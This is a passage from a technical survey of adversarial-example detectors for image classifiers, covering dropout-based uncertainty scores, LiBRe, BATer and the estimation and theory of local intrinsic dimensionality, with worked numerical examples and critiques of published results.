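where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This equals the variance of each class's probability over the runs, summed over the classes. Feinman and colleagues use T = 50 runs. They describe averaging over the classes where the formula sums, which divides every score by the number of classes and leaves the ranking unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found that the number of runs made little difference above 20. The extra computation is modest in these networks, since only the layers after the first dropout need repeating.

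Suppose there are two classes and four runs. If the first class gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98, their variance is 0.00005. The second class's probabilities are one minus these, so they have the same variance, and the two variances add up to a score of 0.0001. If the first class instead gets 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, so that two runs predict each class, the variance is 0.0725 and the score is 0.145.

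Four runs that each output exactly 0.5 give a score of 0, although 0.5 means the two classes are equally likely, which is the least certain prediction possible. The score measures how much the outputs vary between runs, and these outputs are identical.

### Different kinds of uncertainty

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. A model has epistemic uncertainty when it has seen too little data of a certain kind, and aleatoric uncertainty when the input itself is ambiguous, like a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. More data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, a detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty.

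They compare three measures. Predictive entropy, −Σ ȳⱼ log ȳⱼ over the classes j, uses only the average prediction ȳ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable, and it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs from the predictive entropy, leaving only the disagreement between runs. It can also be read as how much we would expect to learn about the network's weights from the input's true label. Softmax variance is the BU score above. The table applies all three to the example, using natural logarithms, so the highest possible entropy for two classes is 0.693.

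| Four runs (probability of the first class) | Softmax variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.098 | 0.0013 |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.145 | 0.688 | 0.161 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

Entropy hardly separates the second row from the third, while mutual information and softmax variance separate them completely. Smith and Gal show that softmax variance is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, which could explain why this ad hoc score works. The approximation is rough, however. The two values are close in the second row, but in the first row mutual information is about 13 times the variance, because mutual information gives more weight to disagreement about small probabilities.

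To see whether the distinction matters for images, Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first was to average the pixels, which gives two overlaid digits, unlike anything in the training set. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Averaging those numbers and rebuilding gives an ambiguous but plausible digit. They compared the halfway points for 3,000 pairs of digits from different classes. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend and did not separate them, but mutual information was clearly higher for the overlaid digits. A detector based on entropy would therefore wrongly flag handwriting that is merely hard to read.

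They then tried detection on photographs of cats and dogs, using a ResNet that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They retrained only the end of the network, applied dropout there, and measured uncertainty over 20 runs. Normal and noisy images together formed the negative class. At the smaller of two perturbation sizes, mutual information had an AUC of 72.8% against BIM and 65.7% against a variant of BIM that builds up momentum from step to step. Against FGSM, its AUC was 55.7%, and it fell to 49.7%, no better than guessing, on the FGSM examples that changed the predicted label.

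Predictive entropy from the same runs had AUCs of 7.1% against BIM and 4.8% against the momentum variant. The AUCs were this low because the network was, unexpectedly, more confident about the adversarial images than about real cats and dogs. Flagging low entropy instead of high raises the AUC against BIM to 92.9%, and entropy then separates both attacks from ordinary photographs better than mutual information did. Smith and Gal nevertheless conclude that only mutual information gives a useful result.

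### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

Smith and Gal also looked for places where dropout gives low uncertainty when it should not. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each MNIST digit to two numbers and can decode any pair of numbers into an image. They then decoded pairs from across this two-dimensional space and measured the classifier's uncertainty about each image.

The uncertainty looked sensible close to the training digits. Further out there were "holes", where the images were nonsense but the network was still confident. It classified one shapeless image as a 2 with high confidence. The network would be no more uncertain about an adversarial example in a hole than about a normal image.

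Their explanation relies on the KL divergence in Gal and Ghahramani's argument. It penalises q heavily for including weights that are very unlikely under the posterior, and much less for leaving out weights that are likely. The fit therefore tends to settle around one group of good weights and miss other groups that explain the data just as well. Dropout produces many different networks, but all come from switching off parts of the same trained network, so they can share its mistakes.

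If that is right, combining several networks trained from different random starting points should help, because they may settle in different groups. When Smith and Gal pooled the runs of a small ensemble of dropout networks, some of the holes filled in. They showed this only on the map and did not test the ensemble as a detector. They also note that the ensemble is not guaranteed to reproduce the true posterior.

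### The BIM-b reversal

Feinman and colleagues made the same paired comparisons for uncertainty as for density. The table gives the share of adversarial examples with higher uncertainty than the original image or its noisy copy.

| Attack | MNIST: higher than original | MNIST: higher than noisy copy | CIFAR-10: higher than original | CIFAR-10: higher than noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
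| BIM-a | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| BIM-b | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| C&W (L0 form) | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

Most attacks raise uncertainty, as the theory predicts. The exception is BIM-b, which lowered the uncertainty of 96% of the CIFAR-10 images. BIM-a raised uncertainty, so BIM-b's extra steps must cause the difference.

When an adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary, dropping a few units can return the prediction to the original class. Once the wrong class has a large lead, the same random changes have almost no effect on the predicted probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and dropout shifts the winning class's logit lead by up to 2 in either direction. With an average lead of 2, the probability of the winning class ranges from 50% to 98% over the runs. With an average lead of 20, it stays above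 99.9999%. The logits vary just as much in both cases, but the softmax removes nearly all of the variation in the second.

Changing the measure of disagreement would not help. Smith and Gal note that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it must be small whenever the average prediction is nearly certain. The softmax variance is similarly bounded. Most attacks raise the probability of a wrong class or lower that of the right one, and if they continue for long enough, they reduce all these measures as a side effect.

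The reversal is probably weaker on MNIST because the network's predictions on normal digits already vary very little under dropout, so uncertainty has little room to fall. The CIFAR-10 network is less accurate, and its predictions on ordinary photographs presumably vary more.

This is a serious weakness, because an attacker needs no knowledge of the detector to run BIM for more steps. It also explains why the uncertainty detector that Ma and colleagues trained on FGSM examples failed on BIM-b. Flagging both unusually low and unusually high uncertainty would catch both versions of BIM, but an attacker could probably stop between the two, when the uncertainty is in its normal range.

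Feinman and colleagues rely on kernel density to cover this case. This works on CIFAR-10, where nearly all BIM-b examples had a lower density than their originals. In *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Chen and Wu (2022) use the same uncertainty score on classifiers of brain recordings. They describe the reasoning as an assumption that when a network is very confident about an adversarial example, the example lies far from normal data, where a distance-based score can find it. However, an attack doesn't have to produce examples far from normal data.

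### An independent test

Carlini and Wagner reimplemented the dropout detector with 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02 on the summed variance. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with a false alarm rate below 1%. It caught 75% of the examples made with the L2 version of their own attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, when the attack was not adapted to evade the detector.

They were surprised that dropout uncertainty did better on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, where kernel density had failed in the same study. At low attack confidence, their attack leaves the image near a decision boundary, where dropout should be most sensitive. They give no false alarm rate for CIFAR-10, so the figure for that dataset is hard to judge. A less certain classifier would also give normal images higher uncertainty scores, so a fixed threshold might flag many of them.

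An attacker who knew about the detector fooled it 98% of the time on MNIST, with a mean L2 change of 3.68, compared with 2.05 for the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed a mean change of 1.1, about five times the usual size. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they examined that was "not completely broken", and they named randomisation as the most promising direction for further work.

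### LiBRe: an ensemble at the end of the network

Two detectors from 2021 also run an input through several versions of a network, but create those versions without dropout. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a trained network and makes 20 copies of its last block of layers, which all share the remaining layers. It then trains the whole network a little further, sending each training image to one randomly chosen copy, which encourages the copies to differ. The design resembles Smith and Gal's ensemble but needs much less computation, because the shared layers run only once per input.

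Deng and colleagues also measure something else. They use the variance of the features that the copies produce, before any softmax. For T feature lists zᵢ with average z̄, the score is

U(x) = (1/(T−1)) · (Σ ‖zᵢ‖² − T·‖z̄‖²)

They also change the training by adding random noise to training images and penalising the network when two of its copies give similar features for the same noisy image. They do this to make the detector sensitive to altered images in general without training it on any particular attack.

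Deng and colleagues tested LiBRe on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The AUC was at least 98.3% against each of ten attacks, and classification accuracy stayed at about 76%. Kernel density and LID each matched LiBRe on most attacks, but their lowest AUCs were 62.4% and 76.2%, even though the researchers trained both separately for every attack. On examples transferred from a larger ResNet, LiBRe scored between 98.2% and 100%, and ordinary dropout between 60.5% and 72.3%. LiBRe also worked well for face recognition, and for locating objects in photographs, where its AUCs were between 93.6% and 97.2%.

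The most informative comparison is between the two ways of measuring variance. The table gives AUCs on ImageNet. PGD (projected gradient descent) and DIM are both versions of BIM. PGD usually starts from a random point near the image, and DIM randomly resizes and pads the image at each step.

| Method and measure | FGSM | C&W | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, softmax variance | 75.9% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 75.2% |
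| Dropout, feature variance | 60.7% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 62.8% |
| LiBRe, softmax variance | 70.8% | 10.7% | 36.1% | 65.0% |
| LiBRe, feature variance | 100.0% | 98.5% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

The first row shows the BIM-b reversal again, on a much larger network. An AUC of 1.3% means that the C&W examples almost always had a lower softmax variance than normal images. Measuring the variance of the features instead, with the same kind of dropout network, gives an AUC of 98.0%. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the softmax discarding information that the class prediction doesn't need. The difference is also consistent with the flattening described above. When the wrong class scores far above the others, the probabilities stop changing, but the features behind them still vary.

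The C&W result seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner's finding that softmax variance caught 95% of such attacks on CIFAR-10, probably because the attacks were quite different. Deng and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for 20 steps with a fixed limit on the change, which may have moved the images well past the decision boundary.

Much of LiBRe's advantage over earlier Bayesian networks comes from the noisy training images. Deng and colleagues also tested a network with Gaussian random weights in its last layers, and its AUC against FGSM rose from 2.9% to 99.0% when they added the same training on noise. LiBRe is trained to be uncertain about images with random changes, many of them as large as the attacks, so it would probably also flag a harmlessly grainy photograph. This is a problem for anyone who uses noisy images as a control. LiBRe's AUCs measure only how well it separates attacks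 from normal images, and the attacks were designed to change the averaged prediction but not to keep the uncertainty low.

### BATer: comparing whole distributions of features

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) make every weight random. Their network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the usual number of parameters, and draws each weight anew from its Gaussian distribution for every run.

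Their detector, BATer, collects an input's activations in a hidden layer over several runs and pools them into one distribution, rather than using the variance directly. It compares this distribution with the one that training examples of the predicted class produce in the same layer. It does so using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the numbers in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Logistic regression then combines the distances from several layers. In comparing an input with its predicted class, BATer is closer to kernel density than to the BU score.

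The randomness was essential, at least on CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to an ordinary network, the AUC against PGD was between 41.0% and 72.9%, depending on the class, compared with 91.5% to 99.5% with random weights. On MNIST, the ordinary network reached at least 87.4% for every class.

The full BATer method had AUCs of 97.1% to 99.9% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against C&W, FGSM and PGD. On a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes, its AUCs were between 94.1% and 98.9%, higher than those of LID and kernel density for every attack except PGD. At a false alarm rate of 1%, though, LID detected more adversarial examples than BATer for all three attacks on the ImageNet subset. The gap was largest for C&W, where LID detected 40.1% of the examples and BATer 14.6%, even though BATer had the higher AUC.

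BATer also did well against C&W examples made at higher attack confidences of 10 and 20, with AUCs of at least 98.3%. This result depends on knowing the attack, because Li and colleagues choose layers by checking how well each one detects examples of that attack. Different layers worked best at high confidence, so a defender who had picked layers for low-confidence attacks might do worse.

They went further than Deng and colleagues by designing an attack against their own detector. They had noticed that PGD examples produce more widely spread activations than normal images, so they added a term to PGD that keeps all the class scores close together. The table compares PGD with and without this term.

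| Dataset | PGD: AUC | PGD: caught at 1% false alarms | Modified PGD: AUC | Modified PGD: caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 73.3% | 94.5% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 81.3% | 89.3% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet subset | 97.6% | 72.9% | 91.5% | 22.1% |

Li and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 performance as "not bad", which may be a fair description of the AUC, but at a strict threshold the detector missed nearly all adversarial examples. The attack is also fairly mild, since it targets a property that tends to correlate with the detector's score rather than the score itself. They chose it because they thought gradients through the Wasserstein distance would be hard to obtain. But for one-dimensional distributions, that distance is computed by sorting the two sets of numbers and comparing them in order, which allows gradients almost everywhere, so a more direct attack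 is probably possible.

### Recent work

Researchers still use uncertainty for detection. *USAD* (2026) combines it with a statistical test. Both USAD and SAMMD, the method it is compared with, have difficulty detecting very small perturbations. Against BIM, USAD's detection score was 0.196 out of 1 at the smallest of eight perturbation sizes, 0.634 at the next and 1.000 from the sixth onwards. SAMMD reached only 0.970 at the largest size.

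*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) targets the uncertainty itself. It trained a small Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of ten units, on MNIST digits. The network's entropy was low on digits and high on notMNIST, a set of images of letters, so it separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The attack altered images to change this entropy. Raising it on normal digits was easy, and at the strongest setting shown, the network became nearly useless for separating the two sets. An attacker could use this to flood a detector with false alarms.

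Lowering the entropy of the letters also worked, but it was harder. Lowering entropy matters more than raising it to an attacker trying to evade a dropout detector, so the result is slightly encouraging for this kind of detection. But the network had only twenty hidden units, so it was much smaller than a ResNet, and on larger networks BIM-b and the C&W attack lowered softmax variance though neither was designed to.

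## Local intrinsic dimensionality and how it is estimated

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and kernel density are both computed from the distances between an input and nearby training examples. Density depends on how close those neighbours are, while LID depends on how quickly their number grows as the search radius increases.

### From volume to dimension

The volume of a ball of radius r in m dimensions is proportional to r^m. Doubling the radius doubles the length of a line segment, multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and multiplies the volume of a solid ball by 8. Anyone who knows the volumes V₁ and V₂ at two radii r₁ and r₂ can therefore work out the dimension:

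m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

With data, we count the points inside each ball instead of measuring its volume. If 10 data points lie within distance 1 of an input and 80 lie within distance 2, then m = ln(80/10) / ln(2/1) = 3. The answer would be 3 even if each point were a list of 1,000 activations, because the formula uses only distances and counts.

LID replaces the counts with probabilities. Write F(r) for the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the input x. Comparing the radius r with a slightly larger one, (1+ε)r, and letting ε shrink to zero gives

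LID(r) = lim ln(F((1+ε)r)/F(r)) / ln(1+ε) = r·F′(r)/F(r)

where F′(r) is the slope of F at r. The result is roughly the percentage by which the probability grows when the radius grows by 1%. If F(r) = c·r^m, the formula gives r·c·m·r^(m−1) / (c·r^m) = m at every radius. The constant c, which reflects how densely the data lie around x, cancels out. The LID of x itself is the limit of LID(r) as r goes to 0. This definition comes from Michael Houle, one of the authors of the LID detector, and it requires F to be positive and smooth at the radii in question.

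For most data, LID(r) changes with the radius r. Suppose the data fill a sheet of paper 0.1 mm thick. When r is much smaller than the thickness, the number of points within r grows like r³, but when r is a few centimetres, it grows like r². LID(r) therefore approaches 3 as r approaches zero, but a sample whose points are a centimetre apart would give an estimate close to 2. Any estimate uses neighbours at some distance from the input, so it describes the data at that scale.

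When the data near x are spread evenly over a flat m-dimensional surface, the LID is exactly m. Otherwise it may not be a whole number, and Ma and colleagues treat it as a rough indication of the dimension of the surface that best fits the nearby data.

### Estimating LID from neighbour distances

Nobody knows F for real images, so the detector has to estimate LID from a sample. Let r₁ to rₖ be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The estimate assumes that F follows a power law out to the farthest of them, F(r) = F(rₖ)·(r/rₖ)^m, and looks for the value of m that makes the observed distances most likely:

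1. Under the power law, a neighbour inside radius rₖ lies within a smaller radius r with probability (r/rₖ)^m. The probability density of its distance is therefore m·r^(m−1)/rₖ^m.
2. The log-likelihood of m is the sum of ln m + (m−1)·ln rᵢ − m·ln rₖ over the k−1 neighbours inside the farthest one.
3. The likelihood is highest where the derivative with respect to m is zero, which means (k−1)/m = Σ ln(rₖ/rᵢ).
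4. Solving for m gives (k−1) / Σ ln(rₖ/rᵢ).

Ma and colleagues use k in place of k−1:

estimated LID = k / Σ ln(rₖ/rᵢ)

Their sum also includes the farthest neighbour, whose term is ln(rₖ/rₖ) = 0. This version is also a maximum-likelihood estimate, obtained by treating the farthest distance as data too and fitting F(rₖ) together with m. The two estimates differ by a factor of k/(k−1), or about 5% for 20 neighbours. Statisticians call the second version the Hill estimator and have used it since 1975 for quantities that follow power laws. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived an estimator of this kind from a model in which neighbours appear at random as the radius grows.

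Extreme value theory, which studies the smallest and largest values in a sample, gives the power law some justification. If the LID of x exists and F is smooth, F approaches a power law as the radius shrinks, with the LID as its exponent. The accuracy of this approximation at the distance to the k-th neighbour depends on the data.

Two examples with k = 4 show how the estimate behaves.

| Neighbour distances | ln(r₄/rᵢ) for each neighbour | Sum | Estimated LID |
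|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.693, 0.357, 0.105, 0 | 1.155 | 3.5 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.0 | 0.223, 0.105, 0.051, 0 | 0.380 | 10.5 |

The LID is high in the second row because the neighbours are bunched near the outer edge, as points scattered evenly through a high-dimensional ball would be. The region within half the radius contains a quarter of a disc's area but only 0.1% of a ten-dimensional ball's volume.

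The formula uses only ratios of distances, so doubling all the activations in a layer leaves the LID unchanged. The same doubling would make a previously tuned kernel density bandwidth wrong.

### How large the error is

If the power law holds exactly, ln(rₖ/rᵢ) for each inner neighbour follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/m. It follows that the estimate has mean m·k/(k−2) and a standard deviation equal to that mean divided by √(k−3).

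With k = 20, the number of neighbours that Ma and colleagues used on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimate is on average 11% too high, and its standard deviation is 24% of its mean. For an input with a true LID of 10, the estimates would average 11.1, with a standard deviation of 2.7. With k = 4, the estimate is on average twice the true value, and its standard deviation is as large as its mean. Estimates for two inputs with the same true LID would then differ by a factor of at least three, as the 3.5 and 10.5 above do, about one time in five.

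The bias doesn't harm a detector, because it multiplies every input's score by the same factor, but the spread does. If every normal input had the same LID and every adversarial input had an LID 1.5 times as high, a detector using one estimate from 20 neighbours would have an AUC of about 89%, or about 98% if the adversarial LID were twice as high. Real inputs differ in their true LID, which makes detection harder.

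A larger k reduces the spread, to about 10% for k = 100, but also includes more distant neighbours, for which the power law is less likely to hold. Ma and colleagues look for a k large enough to give a stable estimate but small enough to keep the neighbours local. Their detector takes its 20 neighbours from a minibatch of only 100 random images, so the neighbours make up a fifth of the sample. They concede that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, but argue that the classifier trained on the estimates more than compensates for this instability.

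*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that researchers have developed many dimension estimators but have little guidance on how to use them reliably.

### Two points with the same density

Ma and colleagues motivate LID with a constructed example of one normal and one adversarial point, each with 50 neighbours. The two points have the same kernel density and the same mean distance to their neighbours (0.19), but the estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

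Under the estimator's formula, an LID of 1.53 means that the geometric mean of the neighbour distances is 52% of the distance to the farthest neighbour, and an LID of 4.36 means that it is 80%. The normal point, which has the lower LID, has some neighbours very close to it and others well away, while the adversarial point's neighbours lie at more similar distances, with few close by. The two points can still have the same average neighbour distance, because the normal point's very near and far neighbours can balance out.

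With 50 neighbours the relative spread of the estimate is about 15%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The LID of 4.36 can't be a literal dimension, though, because the example is two-dimensional. Here a high LID means the point has a gap around it. The example proves that density can miss such a gap, but not that real adversarial examples have one, or that their density is normal when they do.

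### Why adversarial examples might have a higher LID

Ma and colleagues offer a geometric argument, which they describe as an "initial intuition". It goes roughly as follows:

1. A normal image x lies on a surface S near which the data of its kind lie, and its LID is the dimension of S.
2. An attack can change every coordinate of x, so the adversarial example x′ almost certainly leaves S. It then lies in an adversarial region with many more dimensions than S, and its LID is the dimension of that region.
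3. Because x′ is close to S, some of its neighbours come from S. If nearly all of them did, x′ would probably not be adversarial, so the rest must come from other surfaces.
4. Neighbours from several surfaces together span more dimensions than any one surface does, and the estimated LID rises.

Step 1 follows from the definition of LID if the data have a smooth density on S, but the other steps are less certain.

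The claim in step 2 that attacks leave the surface has some theoretical support. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) studies two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer of rectified linear units (units that output zero when their input is negative) and a linear output layer. It proves that when the data have fewer dimensions than the space they lie in, ordinary training leaves such a network more vulnerable to changes that point off the data's surface, without affecting its accuracy on normal data. Nobody has shown that the proof extends to the much deeper networks in the detection experiments.

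However, the claim about the LID of x′ doesn't follow, because LID describes the distances from x′ to normal data, not the size or shape of the adversarial region. If there are no normal data within some distance of x′, F(r) is zero for small r and the limit that defines LID does not exist. If the data are scattered thinly in every direction around S, x itself has the full dimension in the limit, just as the sheet of paper has three dimensions at small enough scales.

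Step 3 is plausible for a large sample but describes the actual detector less well. A random minibatch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten of each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of even a normal image will almost always include several from other classes.

The mistake in Step 4 is to equate the number of dimensions a set of points spans with the rate at which the number of points grows with radius. At the point where two straight lines of data cross, the neighbours span a plane, but doubling the radius only doubles their number, so the LID is 1, the same as on a single line. Adding more surfaces through a point never raises its LID above the dimension of the highest-dimensional surface.

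### What a gap does to the estimate

A simpler mechanism can still raise the estimate. Suppose the data spread evenly over a flat two-dimensional sheet, and an input sits at height h above it. There are no neighbours closer than h. Beyond that distance, the number of neighbours within radius r grows in proportion to r² − h², which gives

LID(r) = 2 / (1 − h²/r²)

Suppose an input lies at height h above a flat, evenly sampled two-dimensional sheet of data. The local dimensionality is very large at radii just beyond h, because the number of neighbours rises from zero over a tiny increase in radius. Farther out, it falls back towards 2. The estimator averages over all the neighbours, and with a large sample its result depends only on the ratio of h to the distance to the farthest neighbour. The estimate is 2.1 when h is 10% of that distance, 3.7 at 50% and about 20 at 90%, although the sheet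 and the input together occupy only three dimensions. Adding a parallel sheet at the same distance on the other side of the input would not change these estimates, because it would double the number of neighbours within every radius.

The gap between a point and the sheet raises the estimate noticeably only if it is comparable to the distances between neighbours. In pixel space, the gap is far too small. The C&W examples that Ma and colleagues made on CIFAR-10 differ from their originals by an average L2 distance of 0.37, while two photographs whose 3,072 pixel values differ by an average of 0.2 are at least 11 apart. A gap of 0.37 in a neighbourhood of that size would raise the sheet's estimate by less than 1%.

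The LID rises much only if the network magnifies the adversarial change enough to move the image's features far relative to the distances between training images. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' observations on CIFAR-10, where the estimates began to separate adversarial images from the others only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network.

At the softmax layer, Ma and colleagues found that noisy images had nearly the same LID scores as normal ones, while C&W examples had clearly higher scores. Geometry alone does not explain this difference. Random noise in 3,072 dimensions points almost entirely off any surface with far fewer dimensions, so if only geometry mattered, a noisy image should have at least as high an LID as an adversarial image with a change of the same size. The difference must come from how the network responds to the two kinds of change. Szegedy and colleagues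 had found that networks mostly tolerate random noise but react strongly to an adversarial change of the same size.

LID is therefore easier to understand as a measure of how isolated an input's features are, relative to the scale of their neighbourhood, than as the dimension of an adversarial region. For the same reason, the off-manifold argument alone is not enough to predict how well the detector will work on a particular network or attack.

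### An attempt to prove that LID rises

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, set out to supply the missing theory. They consider an original point a, the perturbed point b and a normal reference point c. The distance from a to c is x, the attack moves the point by δ·x, and y is the distance from b to c. Write F for the distribution of distances from b. For any sufficiently small margin η and a large enough dataset, they bound the LID of b between

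ln(F(y)/F(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) + η) and ln(F(y)/F(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) − η)

These bounds use the two-ball formula with both balls centred on the perturbed point b, one extending to the original point a and the other to the reference point c. They hold only if b is closer to a than to c and LID is continuous at b. Continuity requires F to be positive at arbitrarily small distances from b, so there must be normal data arbitrarily close to b. An adversarial example separated from the data by any gap does not meet this condition.

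The bounds do not establish the positive association between perturbation size and LID that Weerasinghe and colleagues infer from them. As δ grows, the denominators shrink, which alone would raise both bounds, but F(δx) also grows, which lowers the numerators. If F is an exact power law with exponent m, the numerator is m·ln(y/(δx)), and the two effects cancel, leaving both bounds close to m for every δ. The theorem narrows the range of possible LID values for b, given F, but does not show whether b's LID is higher than the original point's.

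In their second theorem, they claim a higher lower bound for attacks that move the point away from c, with ln(1/δ + η) in the denominator. They call this the theorem's most important result, but their proof shows only that the new expression is larger than the old lower bound, not that the LID is at least as large as the new expression. Under an exact power law with x = 1, δ = 0.5 and y = 1.1, the new expression approaches 1.14·m as η shrinks, although the true LID is m.

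The experiments are more useful than the theorems. Weerasinghe and colleagues took 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, moved them in the direction given by a gradient-based attack, and estimated their LID from 100 or 1,000 neighbours. The estimate rose as they moved the images farther. The largest moves were 2.5 times the distance from the image to the reference point, a training image halfway down its list of neighbours, which is far more than an ordinary attack needs. The gap would produce such a rise, since lifting a point off the flat sheet by 2.5 times the radius of its original neighbourhood would raise the estimate from 2 to about 28.

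They also found that only 5.56% of the moves on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10 brought the image closer to the reference point, and took this as evidence that attacks push images away from normal data. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the line joining two given points, so nearly any sizeable move of one point takes it farther from the other. Neither the theorem nor this observation depends on whether the classifier gets the perturbed image wrong, so both would apply equally well to a random change of the same size.

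### High LID as a cause of vulnerability

Separate theoretical work shows that a high LID in the original input makes it easier to attack. Ma and colleagues cite this work as complementary to their own argument, but it does not imply that the attack raises the input's LID.

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. To fool it, an attacker can choose a training example z with the wrong label and move the input x straight towards z until z is the closest. A 2016 technical report by Amsaleg and colleagues with the same title gives the theorem in full. If z starts as the k-th nearest neighbour, the attacker needs to cover only a fraction

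δ ≥ 1 − (2k)^(−2/m) + ε

of the distance, where m is the LID of x and ε can be as small as one likes if the dataset is large enough. The proof draws one ball around x and one around z, each expected to contain half a data point. It then shows that the ball around the moved input that just reaches z fits inside the two, and so contains at most one data point in expectation. The power law converts the ranks of the neighbours into ratios of distances, which is how the LID enters the result.

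The theorem assumes straight-line distance, an LID that is continuous at x, a move of less than half the distance to z, and a dataset that grows without limit. For a 100th neighbour, the half-distance condition restricts the theorem to inputs with an LID above about 15. Its conclusion is about expected ranks, so the theorem does not guarantee success for a particular input in a fixed dataset.

In tests on a billion image descriptors with 128 dimensions each, only 22 of 10,000 inputs needed a larger move than the theoretical bound. On features that deep networks extracted from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, many inputs did, which Amsaleg and colleagues attribute to the much smaller datasets. The required move still shrank as the estimated LID grew, and the researchers conjecture that the same trend holds for deep networks used as classifiers.

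The continuity assumption makes this theorem hard to use as support for the LID detector. As the dataset grows, the k-th neighbour gets closer and the required move shrinks towards zero, so, by continuity, the LID of the moved input approaches that of the original. In the limit where the theorem holds, LID could not distinguish the two.

*High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to retrieval, where a system returns the stored items closest to a query. It considered moves towards or away from a target, and changes in rank in the neighbourhood of either the query or the target. In all four combinations, a smaller perturbation is enough to change the ranking when the intrinsic dimension is higher.

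*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) restates the main result, which is that changing a neighbour's rank from k to a smaller rank t takes a relative move of about 1 − (t/k)^(1/m). The table compares this with the earlier bound for turning the 100th neighbour into the nearest one.

| LID | 2016 bound, share of the distance | 2020 result, share of the distance |
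|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 21% |
| 50 | 19% | 9% |
| 100 | 10% | 4.5% |

Furon, a co-author of both papers, argues that, contrary to the 2020 theorem, a slightly larger move is not certain to succeed. He assumes that the distances from the query are independent draws from one distribution, which approaches a power law near zero. The required move is then random, and he derives its distribution. By his formula, a move of exactly the size in the last column brings the 100th neighbour to first place only 37% of the time, whatever the LID. At an LID of 50, a 90% chance of success requires a move of about 13% of the distance instead of 9%. The overall trend still holds, and his model closely matched six large datasets, apart from some outliers where its assumptions failed.

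Whether dimension also explains the vulnerability of deep networks remains open. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) consistently finds that adversarial examples become easier to construct as input dimension increases. This is hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, for which a linear classifier was no easier to fool. The 2026 paper does not establish whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. It also varies input dimension, which can increase without changing LID. For example, repeating every pixel four times in a set of images doubles all the distances between them without changing their ratios.

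## How the LID detector is built, and later variants

Ma and colleagues' detector computes an LID estimate at every layer of the network, so each input becomes a short list of numbers. A logistic regression then learns which lists are typical of adversarial examples.

### Training the detector

Ma and colleagues start from the test images that the classifier labels correctly, train the detector on 80% of them and hold back the rest for testing. On CIFAR-10 this leaves about 6,760 images for training. They split these at random into minibatches of 100 and process each minibatch as follows:

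1. Attack every image, which gives 100 adversarial copies.
2. Add random noise of the same size to every image, which gives 100 noisy copies.
3. Run all 300 images through the network and record the activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, measure the distance from each of the 300 images to the normal images in the minibatch, and compute the LID estimate from the k nearest.
5. Label the adversarial lists positive and the normal and noisy lists negative.

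The neighbours are always normal images, even for an adversarial or noisy copy. Each convolution, pooling, dropout, activation and softmax step counts as a layer, as does the input itself, so the CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers. The logistic regression is therefore trained on about 20,000 lists of 26 numbers, and it fits one weight per layer plus a constant.

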